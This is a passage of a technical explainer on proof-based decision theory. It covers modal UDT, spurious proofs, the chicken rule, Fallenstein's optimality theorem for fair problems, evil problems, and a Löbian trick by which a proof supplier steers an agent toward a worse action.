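There are finitely many possible actions and utilities, so the agent asks the oracle finitely many questions. If two actions tie for the highest provable utility, the agent takes the one that comes first in a fixed order.

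*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, again writing as cousin_it, 2017) states the rule in this form. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had already described, in 2010, an agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length and then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. The 2011 model with an oracle looked for only one utility per action, so it needed the chicken rule. In the comments on the 2017 post, Slepnev said he could no longer remember why they had needed the chicken rule. Fallenstein pointed to the search for a single utility and guessed that the other formulation hadn't been obvious at the time.

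The agent can also search from the best utility downwards and stop at the first success.

```
A():
    for each utility u, from the highest to the lowest:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
    return a default action
```

Both programs return the same action. The second stops at the highest utility in any provable pair and breaks ties by the order of the actions, as before.

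If every action has some provable utility, the maximising rule is also a special case of the first-proof rule. An agent that searches all its lists from the highest utility to the lowest credits each action with its highest provable utility, then takes the action with the highest credit. So changing the order of the search can be enough to make the repair.

### Why the proof the agent acts on comes true

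Let a* be the best action and u* the utility it yields. If PA proves "A()=a* implies U()=u*", then the agent does as well as possible.

1. The pair (a*, u*) is in the agent's collection. The pair it chooses, (a, u), therefore has a utility u at least as high as u*.
2. The agent takes a, so "A()=a" is true.
3. PA is sound, so "A()=a implies U()=u" is true as well.
4. It follows that U()=u. The agent receives u, which is at least u*.

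Since no action yields more than u*, the agent receives exactly u*. The 2010 post calls the reason "very weird": most of the theorems the agent collects have false premises, because they are about actions it does not take, but the agent makes the premise of the highest-utility theorem true by acting on it.

A spurious proof can assign an action too low or too high a utility, but neither error makes the agent choose wrongly here. Suppose PA proves that taking the $10 bill yields $0. The agent adds this pair to its collection, which also contains the genuine pair for that action, with a higher utility of $10. Now suppose PA proved that taking the $5 bill yields $1,000,000, and that this was the highest utility in the collection. The agent would take the $5 bill, and because PA is sound, U would have to return 1,000,000. But U's code returns 5 for that action, so PA can't have proved this.

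The argument assumes less than the one for the chicken rule. Slepnev's earlier agent broke down if any action lacked a provable utility, whereas this one only needs a proof of the best action's utility. Even without that proof, if PA proves that some action yields 7, the agent receives at least 7, whatever it can prove about the other actions.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes a related difference between satisficers and agents that compare actions. A satisficer takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves some fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. It relies only on a proof about the action it then takes, so that proof can't be vacuous. An agent that finds one utility for each action and compares them also relies on proofs about the actions it rejects, which can be vacuous. The same is true of an agent that abandons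 its fallback action only for something provably better. If its fallback is the $10 bill, it may prove that taking the $10 bill yields $1 and switch to the $5 bill, which makes the proven statement vacuously true.

Fallenstein's distinction helps explain the downward search. The agent first behaves like a satisficer that accepts only the highest utility, then like one that accepts the second highest, and so on. It never has to prove that a rejected action is bad. It moves to a lower utility only after the oracle has answered "no" for every action at the higher one.

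One reader of the 2010 post wondered why the agent couldn't apply this reasoning to itself. The agent has found one utility for each action. If it could prove that there are no others to find, it could work out which action it takes and prove that it does not take the other one. It could then prove anything about the other action, including that it yields a huge utility. The reader then realized that the agent can't prove there are no others to find, because that follows only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

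### What the argument leaves out

The correctness proof does not show that the agent has evaluated its other options correctly. A commenter on the 2010 post imagined an agent that proves "action 1 implies a utility of 5" and "action 2 implies a utility of 1000". The agent takes action 2 and gets 1000, but the argument does not similarly show that action 1 would have yielded 5. For action 1, it shows only that the theorem exists. The commenter did not expect this to cause trouble, and doubted that anyone could construct a world in which the algorithm would intuitively fail to optimise, except one where the proofs are too long to find. Troll Bridge, discussed later, is a serious candidate for such a world.

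The method also works only for an agent's own actions. According to the 2010 post, an agent that tries to reason about another agent in the same way "will fail miserably". The procedure described earlier failed in this way when it named Med as the best action of a program that always returns Low. The procedure can't make the other program return Med, so nothing makes the claim about Med true.

For a similar reason, Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on cousin_it's post, disliked the phrase "logical causality" in its title. He thought it suggested an account of arbitrary mathematical counterfactuals, such as what would follow if π were 3. The maximising rule covers only suppositions about the agent's own action, and uses them only to choose an action.

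### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the maximising rule written in provability logic. The agent's actions and the outcomes become sentences, and a formula specifies when the agent takes each action. This formula may refer to the actions and outcomes only inside boxes, but the formulas for the universe are not restricted in this way. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein explains that this difference matches the one between the two programs, since the universe can run the agent but the agent has to reason about the universe abstractly.

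According to *A primer on provability logic*, the formulas for the agent and the universe together have an essentially unique solution in GL because all the self-reference is inside boxes, and a computer program can calculate that solution. Deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the length of the formula, but the formulas for simple decision problems are short. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* calculates such solutions by the method of stages, but calls the stages worlds of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on.

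The smallest case has two actions and two outcomes. Slepnev's slides use the question "Would you like some chocolate?" Let a mean that the agent says yes and o that it gets the chocolate, which it prefers to not getting it. Ties go to "yes", and the default answer is "no". The agent then satisfies

a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o))

The part before "or" covers the case where PA proves that saying yes brings chocolate. The agent then says yes, because no pair can beat this one. The rest covers the case where the best that PA proves about saying yes is that it brings no chocolate. The agent still says yes if PA doesn't prove that saying no brings chocolate, since "yes" wins ties. In every other case it says no. *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on this translation. Its author wrote it after having to work out the formula from Slepnev's description, which gave the steps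 of an algorithm.

There are four possible offers, and the formula simplifies in each of them.

| Which answer brings chocolate | The agent's formula becomes | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | always true | yes | yes | yes |
| no | □¬a | yes | no | no |
| both | always true | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | □¬a ∨ ¬□a | yes | no | yes |

The last column gives the agent's actual answer, so the agent gets the chocolate whenever some answer brings it. In the second row, a ↔ □¬a is the self-referential sentence p from the introduction to stages, which is equivalent to □⊥. The agent therefore says yes only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent says no and gets the chocolate. cousin_it also works through these offers with the simpler formula a ↔ □(a → o). The results differ only in the last row, where the simpler agent says no, but the answer there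 doesn't affect the outcome.

### The five-and-ten problem in both orders

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that the list of possible utilities contains only $10 and $5, and that the agent tries the $5 bill before the $10 bill. The agent searches downwards from the highest utility, so it first checks whether it can prove that taking the $5 bill yields $10, and then whether it can prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10.

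1. Does PA prove that taking the $5 bill yields $10? U returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 bill, so this implication is true only if the agent does not take it. The agent is in effect asking whether PA proves that it won't take the $5 bill. If so, it takes that bill.
2. Does PA prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10? The answer is always yes, so the agent takes the $10 bill if it gets this far.

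With F for "the agent takes the $5", the two questions amount to one equation:

F ↔ □¬F

The agent that took the $5 under the first-proof rule satisfied F ↔ □F, so Löb's theorem guaranteed a proof of F. Under the new rule, only a proof that the agent does not take the $5 could lead it to take the $5. This makes F equivalent to □⊥, so the agent takes the $5 only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent takes the $10.

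If the agent tries the $10 bill first, it starts by checking whether PA proves that taking the $10 bill yields $10. The answer is yes at every stage, so the agent takes the $10 at every stage, and PA proves that it does.

A longer list of utilities changes the early stages of the search. Suppose the designer includes $15, which U never returns. PA proves that taking a bill yields $15 only if it proves that the agent does not take that bill, so the search now first checks, for each bill in turn, whether PA proves that the agent does not take it.

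| Possible utilities | Bill tried first | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later | Does PA prove which bill the agent takes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $5 | the $5 bill | $5 | $10 | $10 | no |
| $10, $5 | the $10 bill | $10 | $10 | $10 | yes |
| $15, $10, $5 | the $5 bill | $5 | $10 | $10 | no |
| $15, $10, $5 | the $10 bill | $10 | $5 | $10 | no |

The agent gets $10 in every row. When $15 is on the list, it makes the same choice at each stage as the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

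### Harmless spurious proofs

When the list contains only $10 and $5 and the agent tries the $10 bill first, PA proves that the agent does not take the $5 bill. So PA also proves "if the agent takes the $5 bill, it gets $10". The agent collects this spurious proof, but it does no harm because its pair only ties with the genuine pair for the $10 bill, which comes first in the order.

Fallenstein used this example to correct an earlier claim in cousin_it's post that the approach makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein said instead that the agent either obtains the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed. Another commenter summarized the correction: only the malignant spurious counterfactuals need eliminating.

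Suppose PA proves both an action's genuine utility and a different, spurious one. Because the two contradict each other, PA then proves every implication about the action, including that it yields the highest utility on the list. The agent's best pair must therefore have that utility, and because PA is sound, the agent receives it. So an agent that receives anything less has no spurious proofs in its collection.

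This reasoning requires the genuine utility to be provable. If PA can prove a bad utility for an action but no good one, as with crossing in Troll Bridge, the argument has no contradiction to use, and there is no higher provable utility to replace the bad one.

### The chicken rule inside the maximising rule

Demski pointed out that the maximising rule contains a sort of chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action has an arbitrarily good outcome, so the rule favours that action. Fallenstein recalled first hearing of this implicit way of playing chicken from Will Sawin.

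The implicit rule is slightly weaker than the explicit one, under which PA can never prove that the agent won't take a given action. Under the implicit rule, the agent may know that it won't take an action if another action provably yields the best utility on the list and comes first in the order. The agent that tried the $10 bill first was in this position. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that the chicken rule undermines self-knowledge therefore has less force here, but only when the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

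Newcomb's problem is not such a case. In his slides, Slepnev writes the agent's rule for it as a search through three outcomes, from best to worst: getting both the million and the $1,000, getting only the million, and getting only the $1,000. The search begins as follows.

1. If PA proves that one-boxing yields both prizes, one-box.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that two-boxing yields both prizes, two-box.
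3. Otherwise, if PA proves that one-boxing yields only the million, one-box.

The predictor makes it impossible to get both prizes. So PA proves the implication in the first step only if it proves that the agent does not one-box, and it proves the implication in the second step only if it proves that the agent does not two-box. The proof needed in the third step always exists.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
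|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(one-boxing → both prizes) | true | false | false | false |
| □(two-boxing → both prizes) | true | true | false | false |
| □(one-boxing → only the million) | true | true | true | true |
| The agent's choice | one-box | two-box | one-box | one-box |

The agent one-boxes and gets the million. PA can't prove that it one-boxes, because such a proof would make it two-box at stage 1. The impossible outcome at the top of the ranking therefore serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, without a separate check.

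### How much of the search order matters

The maximising rule goes through all the utilities in descending order. Much of this order is unnecessary when PA can prove the true utility of every action, because the first-proof rule then assigns an action only its true utility or the first utility on the rule's list. A theorem of Benson-Tilsen shows which action the agent then takes.

For two actions, the theorem gives a simple test. The agent takes the worse action exactly if the first utility tried for the better action is lower than two numbers:

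- the true utility of the worse action
- the first utility tried for the worse action

If the worse action wins ties, being equal counts as being lower.

Both comparisons matter because of Löb's theorem. Suppose, inside PA, that the agent provably does not take the $10 bill. The agent then assigns the $10 bill the first utility on that bill's list. It assigns the $5 bill either that bill's true utility or the first utility on that bill's list, and PA may not be able to tell which. If both of these are higher than the utility assigned to the $10 bill, the agent rejects the $10 bill in either case, and Löb's theorem applies as it did in the original argument.

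The table applies the test to the five-and-ten problem, breaking ties in favor of the $10 bill. Each list can continue in any order after its first entry.

| First tried for the $5 bill | First tried for the $10 bill | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 | $4 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $3 | $4 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $7 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

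In the fourth row, the agent first takes the $5 bill because it credits that bill with $10 at stage 0. At stage 1 it has to credit the $5 bill with its true value of $5, which is less than the $7 it still credits to the $10 bill, so it switches to the $10 bill and stays with it. When the first value tried for the $10 bill is only $4, as in the second row, the agent never switches.

For more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen says that action A dominates action B if A's true utility and first-tried utility are both higher than B's first-tried utility. There is always exactly one action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates, and the agent takes it.

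Starting the list for the $10 bill at $7 works because the $5 bill is worth less than $7, but a designer may not know this in advance. Suppose action 1 is worth 100 and action 2 is worth 8, both lists start at 7, and ties go to action 2. At stage 0 the credits tie, so the agent takes action 2. From then on it credits action 2 with 8 and action 1 with a spurious 7, so it keeps taking action 2 and never gets the 100 available from action 1. The maximising rule avoids this by starting every list with the highest possible utility, as Benson-Tilsen's result on search orders requires.

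### Expected values and lower bounds

The arguments so far don't require U to return the utility the agent actually receives. If the world contains chance events with known probabilities, U can return an expected utility, as Demski noted in the comments on cousin_it's post. Suppose the agent can take a $10 bill or a ticket that pays $30 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. U calculates the ticket's expected value and returns 15. PA proves "if the agent takes the ticket, U returns 15", and the agent takes the ticket. Soundness guarantees the agent an expected value of $15, though it gets nothing if the coin lands tails.

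Slepnev's slides cover a less obvious example, the absent-minded driver. To get home, a driver has to continue at one intersection and exit at the next, but the two look identical and the driver can't remember whether this is the first or the second. At each intersection the driver sees the result of a coin flip. A strategy specifies what to do on heads and on tails.

| On heads | On tails | Flips that get the driver home | Chance of getting home |
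|---|---|---|---|
| continue | continue | none | 0 |
| continue | exit | heads, then tails | 1/4 |
| exit | continue | tails, then heads | 1/4 |
| exit | exit | none | 0 |

The agent first looks for a strategy that provably gets the driver home for all four pairs of flips, then for one that works for exactly three, and so on downwards. Because the four pairs are equally likely, ranking outcomes by the number of successful pairs also ranks them by expected utility. No strategy works for more than one pair, so the agent chooses one of the two strategies that treat heads and tails differently. The agent is deterministic and all the randomness is in the flips, so there is no need to add random slips to the agent's choice.

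This only works if PA can prove the expected values. Demski observed that expected values are often too hard to calculate in complicated situations, even when the agent knows the exact probabilities. He suggested that the agent prove lower bounds on them instead, as the earlier agent for real-valued utilities does.

The agent is still sure to receive at least the highest bound it proves, but this guarantee is weaker than the one for exact values. Suppose the best lower bounds the agent can prove are 8 for action 1 and 7 for action 2, while the actions' real values are 9 and 12. The agent takes action 1 and gets 9, which is more than the 8 it could prove but less than the 12 it would have got from action 2.

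Spurious proofs also do less harm with lower bounds than with exact values. "The $10 bill yields at least $0" is true even if the agent takes the bill, and it doesn't stop the agent from proving a better bound. An upper bound can rule an action out, so the agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, which compared two-sided ranges, needed a chicken rule again.

Demski also sketched a more general agent that would not need to know in advance what kind of universe it is in. It would assign a prior probability to every possible program and treat the whole collection as its universe. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, also considers every program, but it exchanges actions and observations with its environment through a fixed interface. Demski's agent would have no interface and would affect every program that contained its own algorithm. It would treat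 any program provably equivalent to itself as a copy. Someone would have to specify how much utility each program is worth, which Demski called a non-obvious procedure. There would also be infinitely many possible outcomes, so the finite calculations of modal UDT would no longer apply. Demski concluded that the agent would have to search for proofs for a limited time and act on the highest bound it had found.

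## Which problems the maximising rule is guaranteed to solve

The maximising rule gives an agent at least the highest utility that PA can prove for any of its actions. This guarantee is weak if PA can prove only bad outcomes. Fallenstein found a large class of problems in which modal UDT can still get the best outcome any agent could get, as long as its designer adds a suitable true axiom to PA.

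### What makes a problem fair

To compare agents on the same problem, Fallenstein separates the problem from the agent. A modal decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each possible outcome, ranked from best to worst. The formulas have blanks for the agent's actions, and GL must prove that exactly one outcome occurs. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, with blanks for the outcomes. GL must prove that the agent takes exactly one action.

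As in modal UDT, every blank in a decision theory must be inside a box. *A primer on provability logic* calls formulas that meet this condition "fully modalized". The restriction, which does not apply to decision problems, ensures that every decision theory takes a definite action in every problem.

A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. It is provably fair, or "provably extensional" in the literature, if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In terms of stages, two agents that take the same action at a stage must get the same outcome at that stage, whatever they did at earlier stages.

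Any problem that mentions the agent's action only outside boxes is provably fair. The truth value of the problem's formula at a given stage depends only on the action's truth value at that stage and on parts that do not involve the agent, so replacing the agent with another that takes the same action changes nothing. This follows from propositional logic, so GL proves it. Newcomb's problem is an example, because the predictor runs the agent, which gives M ↔ A with no boxes.

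Whether a formula of the form □φ holds depends on earlier stages, where the two agents may have acted differently. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the large box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. One agent always one-boxes, and another one-boxes if PA is consistent and two-boxes otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents one-box. But the second agent two-boxes at stage 0, so PA does not prove that it one-boxes. It finds the large box empty, while the first agent gets the million.

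A provably fair problem can still contain boxes about other matters, such as whether PA is consistent or what another program does, so PA may be unable to prove which action leads to which outcome.

### The optimality theorem

By Fallenstein's theorem, for every provably fair problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem if it searches for proofs in PA + φ, which is PA with φ as an extra axiom. PA + φ proves a sentence ψ if and only if PA proves φ → ψ, so GL can express provability in PA + φ as □(φ → ψ).

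The proof has four steps.

1. Because the problem is fair, each action has one true outcome, which every agent that takes the action receives.
2. Let φ be the list of these outcomes. For each action, it states what an agent that always takes that action gets. The sentence φ is true.
3. Let a* be an action with the best outcome, o*. Suppose, inside PA + φ, that modal UDT takes a*. It then does the same as an agent that always takes a*, so by fairness it gets the same outcome. According to φ, that outcome is o*. So PA + φ proves "if the agent takes a*, the outcome is o*".
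4. The agent therefore has a proof of the best outcome. Since PA + φ is sound, the earlier argument for the maximising rule applies, and the agent gets o*.

Step 3 requires fairness to be provable, because the agent has to use it in a proof.

The theorem is less trivial than it may seem, because the designer does not need to know the right answers that φ lists. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices.

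The first consistency axiom is ¬□⊥. The second, ¬□□⊥, is stronger and states that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Each later axiom adds another box. The axiom with n boxes is true and holds from stage n onwards. The list φ has no blanks left, so its truth value stops changing at some stage, and because φ is true, it holds from then on. If n is at least that stage, PA can prove φ from the axiom with n boxes.

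A larger n also works for the same problem. The fact about truth values appears in Boolos. Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

### Matching any rival theory

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger form of the theorem, which compares modal UDT with any other modal decision theory T. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action T takes and which outcome T gets.

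The proof in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses the same argument. Suppose the axioms prove that T takes action 3 and gets the second-best outcome. Modal UDT can then prove that if it takes action 3, it does the same as T and so, by fairness, also gets the second-best outcome. It therefore either takes action 3 or acts on a proof that another action leads to an outcome at least as good.

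The agent now needs to know only what one rival does and what it gets, instead of what every action leads to. The original theorem is the special case where the rival always takes the best action.

Neither result extends to problems where the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. For example, suppose the agent gets the good outcome in one problem exactly if PA proves that it takes action 1, and in another exactly if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 wins the first problem and one that always takes action 2 wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

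A decision theory's formulas mention the problem only inside boxes, and every boxed sentence holds at stage 0, so the theory takes the same action at stage 0 in both problems. But winning requires taking action 1 at every stage of the first problem and action 2 at every stage of the second, so the theory cannot win both.

### Evil problems

The optimality theorem supplies an axiom for each fair problem, but no single agent does best on all of them. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simple argument for this. Let XDT be any decision theory, and suppose an agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $2,000 if XDT does not permit taking it, and is empty otherwise. The agent knows how the boxes work.

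- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either box, or a random choice between them, the opaque box is empty. A follower who might take it can do worse than an agent that always takes the transparent box.

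The payoff depends only on which box an agent takes, not on whether the agent follows XDT, and someone can fill the boxes without knowing who will choose. Skalse adds that a standard defence of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not apply to this problem. A causal decision theorist can argue that one-boxers do better only because the predictor gives them better options, but here everyone has the same options.

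Fallenstein had already built a version in provability logic, formalising an argument that a LessWrong user had made in words. These problems are called "evil". For a modal decision theory T, the construction goes as follows.

1. Write a template with two blanks for actions. The outcome is the best one if the two actions differ, and the second-best if they are the same.
2. Put T's own action in both blanks. T mentions outcomes only inside boxes, so the resulting equation has a solution. Call this solution b.
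3. Keep b in the second blank as a fixed sentence, and leave the first blank for whichever agent faces the problem. The agent now gets the best outcome exactly if its action differs from b.
4. When T faces this problem, it takes action b, because b satisfies the equation for T's action and any two solutions are equivalent. T therefore gets only the second-best outcome.

The agent's action appears only in the first blank, outside any box, so the problem is provably fair. An agent that always takes the action that T doesn't take gets the best outcome.

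The method of stages shows which action modal UDT takes when there are two actions and two outcomes, good and bad. Suppose the agent considers action 1 first. On its own evil problem it always gets the bad outcome, so PA proves that an action yields the good outcome only if it proves that the agent does not take that action. At stage 0 the agent takes action 1. At stage 1 it takes action 2, because it has not yet taken it. From stage 2 on it has taken both and can rely only on proofs of the bad outcome. It finds the proof for action 1 first, so it takes action 1.

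| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT in PA takes | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 |
| The problem rewards | action 2 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 |
| Modal UDT in PA + ¬□□⊥ takes | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 | action 2 |

The last row shows the same decision rule with a stronger axiom. From stage 2 on, the problem always rewards action 2, so PA + ¬□□⊥ proves that action 2 yields the good outcome. The stronger agent takes action 2 and wins. But it loses on an evil problem of its own, and every agent with a still stronger consistency axiom also has an evil problem on which it loses.

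### Whether the rival chooses better

One reply to evil problems is that the rival wins because it knows more, not because it chooses better. In the table, modal UDT loses because PA cannot prove that the problem rewards action 2. Finding the right answer requires working out what modal UDT does, which takes stronger axioms than modal UDT has. Christiano's comparison supports this reply, because modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if it can prove which action the rival takes and what utility the rival gets.

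The reply explains each defeat but does not produce an undefeated agent, because adding the missing axiom to modal UDT creates a different agent, which has its own evil problem.

Skalse considers a similar reply. An agent that knows it follows XDT can work out its own choice. It therefore has different beliefs when it chooses than an agent that follows another theory, even though both face identical boxes and make identical observations. If two agents face the same problem only when their beliefs match, then no other agent has done better than the XDT agent on the same problem.

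This standard would rule out Newcomb's problem, one of the main comparisons between evidential and causal decision theory, because followers of the two theories who can predict their own choices also have different beliefs about the opaque box.

One could also reply that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because if it recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty and its followers would get nothing. Skalse finds this reply reasonable but awkward. An agent that follows another theory and takes the opaque box for $2,000 hardly seems mistaken, so the right choice would have to depend on which theory the agent follows.

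### When PA cannot prove the useful facts

Modal UDT can also fail on a much simpler fair problem if it uses only PA. Suppose action 1 yields the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 yields it otherwise. In each case, the other action yields the bad outcome. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 1, but PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein says informally that modal UDT does not prove here that any action implies any outcome, so it takes its default action. A calculation by stages, which is not Fallenstein's, gives a different result. Suppose the agent tries action 1 first.

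1. At stage 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the agent takes action 1. Since □⊥ holds at this stage, the problem rewards action 2, and the outcome is bad.
2. At stage 1 the agent can no longer prove that action 1 yields the good outcome. It has not yet taken action 2, so the corresponding claim about action 2 still holds vacuously. It takes action 2. The problem now rewards action 1, so the outcome is bad again.
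3. At stage 2 both actions have yielded the bad outcome. The agent first finds the proof that action 1 yields the bad outcome, and takes action 1. This time the outcome is good.
4. At stage 3 action 1 has yielded both outcomes, so no implication about it has held at every earlier stage. Action 2 has yielded only the bad outcome. The agent takes action 2, gets the bad outcome, and does the same at every later stage.

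The only implication from an action to an outcome that PA proves is "If I take action 2, the outcome is bad", so the agent takes action 2 and never uses its default. Under the maximising rule, the agent chooses an action that provably yields the worst outcome over one for which PA proves no outcome.

The order of the search matters too. If the agent tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at stages 0 and 1 and action 1 from stage 2 on. By stage 2 the problem rewards action 1, so PA proves that action 1 yields the good outcome.

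| Axioms | Action tried first | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | action 1 | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 | action 2 | bad |
| PA | action 2 | action 2 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 | good |
| PA + ¬□⊥ | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 | good |
| PA + ¬□⊥ | action 2 | action 2 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 | good |

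As the optimality theorem predicts, adding the axiom that PA is consistent solves the problem in either order.

### Informative problems

The optimality theorem judges an agent by whether a different agent would have done better in its place. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls this a physical counterfactual. A logical counterfactual is what would have happened if the same agent had taken a different action. The theorem uses physical counterfactuals because they seemed easier to reason about when Fallenstein and Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher visiting MIRI, worked on the first version. The post argues that "we really care about" logical counterfactuals.

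The definition of an action's outcome borrows the test that modal UDT uses. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this outcome" and does not prove that the agent won't take the action. The second condition excludes spurious proofs. The definition therefore gives no answer for an action if PA proves that the agent won't take it, or if PA proves no outcome for it.

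A problem is "fully informative" for an agent if every action leads to exactly one outcome in this sense. On such a problem, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. Its search can't stop at a better outcome, because no action provably yields one. It must stop by the time it reaches a best action, because the required proof exists.

Whether a problem is fully informative also depends on the agent. The five-and-ten problem with only $10 and $5 on the list is fully informative for an agent that tries the $5 bill first. If the agent tries the $10 bill first, PA proves that it does not take the $5 bill, so the definition gives no outcome for that action, but the agent still gets the $10. The post therefore also counts a problem as "sufficiently informative" if PA proves that some action yields the best possible outcome. Soundness guarantees that modal UDT then gets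 that outcome.

The problem about PA's consistency is neither fully nor sufficiently informative for an agent that tries action 1 first, because PA proves no outcome for action 1. An observer therefore at least knows not to expect a good choice. A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposed a broader definition, in which the proof of an action's outcome may also use a true axiom that does not rule out the action. Using the axiom that PA is consistent, one can prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so by this definition the agent could have done better.

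In the two-action example, modal UDT's own evil problem is fully informative, and both actions lead to the bad outcome. Modal UDT therefore could not have done better by acting differently, although another agent could have won.

*Third-person counterfactuals* calls its optimality result "rather trivial". To test whether the agent is optimal, it uses the same kind of proof that the agent uses to choose, so the test can repeat the agent's mistakes. This happens in a fully informative problem discussed later alongside Troll Bridge.

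## Limited proof searches and proofs supplied by others

With a provability oracle, an agent following the maximising rule can use every relevant theorem. Without one, it can use only the proofs it finds within some limit or is given by others. Part of the rule's guarantee still holds. If the highest utility in the available proofs is 5, the agent takes the action proved to yield 5 and, because PA is sound, receives 5. But it may miss an action worth 10 whose proof lies beyond the limit.

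The agent could try to rule this out by requiring a proof that "if I take a, the utility is u, and if I do not take a, the utility is at most u", but a supplier can exploit an agent that acts on any such proof. A single proof of this kind seems to settle the choice, and the agent could accept it from anyone because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

### A planted proof

cousin_it describes the trick with three programs. U is the universe, A is the agent, and Q is the supplier, whose output is the proof that A receives.

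```
U():
    if A(Q()) is 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
       "A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U() is at most u":
        return a
    otherwise: choose in some other way
```

The supplier has to be a program because a proof cannot be long enough to contain statements about A(P) with P written out in full, but it can contain the code of Q, which is short.

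The supplier wants the agent to take action 1, which is worth 5, instead of action 2, which is worth 10. Let X be the statement, in the required form, that U returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and at most 5 if it does not. Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof.

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of X and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof. It is valid and has the right form, so the agent takes action 1.
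3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent took action 1.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the three programs, so PA can prove □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q's search therefore succeeds, and the agent gets 5. The argument does not depend on the value of action 2, so the trick works however much that action is worth.

One commenter asked whether this meant that PA had proved something false, but then realized that the second half of X is true because the agent takes action 1. Requiring a claim about the alternatives achieves nothing, because that claim can be vacuously true.

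Nesov traced the problem to the way Q searches. An ordinary search accepts any proof of the right form, including the natural proof that action 2 is best, but Q accepts only a proof of X. If Q also accepted natural proofs, it might find one before it found a proof of X, so the provability of X would not show that Q returns a proof of X. Step 1 would then fail, and Löb's theorem would not apply. Step 2 also requires the agent to act on the proof it receives. Under the first-proof rule, the order of the list has the same effect as Q's selective search, because it puts $0 ahead of the true value of the $10 bill.

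Such a search can arise without a malicious supplier. cousin_it gives the example of a designer who decides to look first at actions likely to have short proofs. If U runs a long computation before returning 10, only the natural proof gets longer, so this search may find the spurious one first. If that computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

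Q also has to find its proof, and a search through all proofs takes exponential time. Slepnev asked whether a supplier could construct the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. He had tried to do this and failed, and a commenter offered only a sketch.

The same discussion also covered whether a universe could mislead an agent that searches honestly, that is, one that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one of the right form. A commenter tried several universes that themselves searched for proofs about the agent, so that the misleading proof would come first. Slepnev found gaps in some of the arguments. The commenter withdrew another attempt after noticing that the universe's first search would succeed against any agent, so no agent could reach the 10.

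### Searching further after finding a proof

Nesov's oracle-free version of the chicken rule requires knowing in advance an upper bound on the length of the genuine proofs. Slepnev, who gives Nesov part of the credit, removed this requirement with an agent that uses the proofs it finds to determine how much further to search.

```
A():
    search for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u"
        until there is at least one for every action a
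    L = the length of the longest of these proofs
    for each action a:
        if "A() is not a" has a proof shorter than 10^L: return a
    return the action with the highest utility found
```

Consider again a universe that returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Suppose the first search finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0.

1. A proof has to state what it proves, and here that includes the code of U. So L is probably at least as large as that code.
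2. The genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 is short, because it follows from the code of U. It is well within 10^L.
3. The two proofs combine into a proof that the agent does not take action 2, which is also shorter than 10^L.
4. The agent finds this proof in its second search and takes action 2. PA has then proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound.

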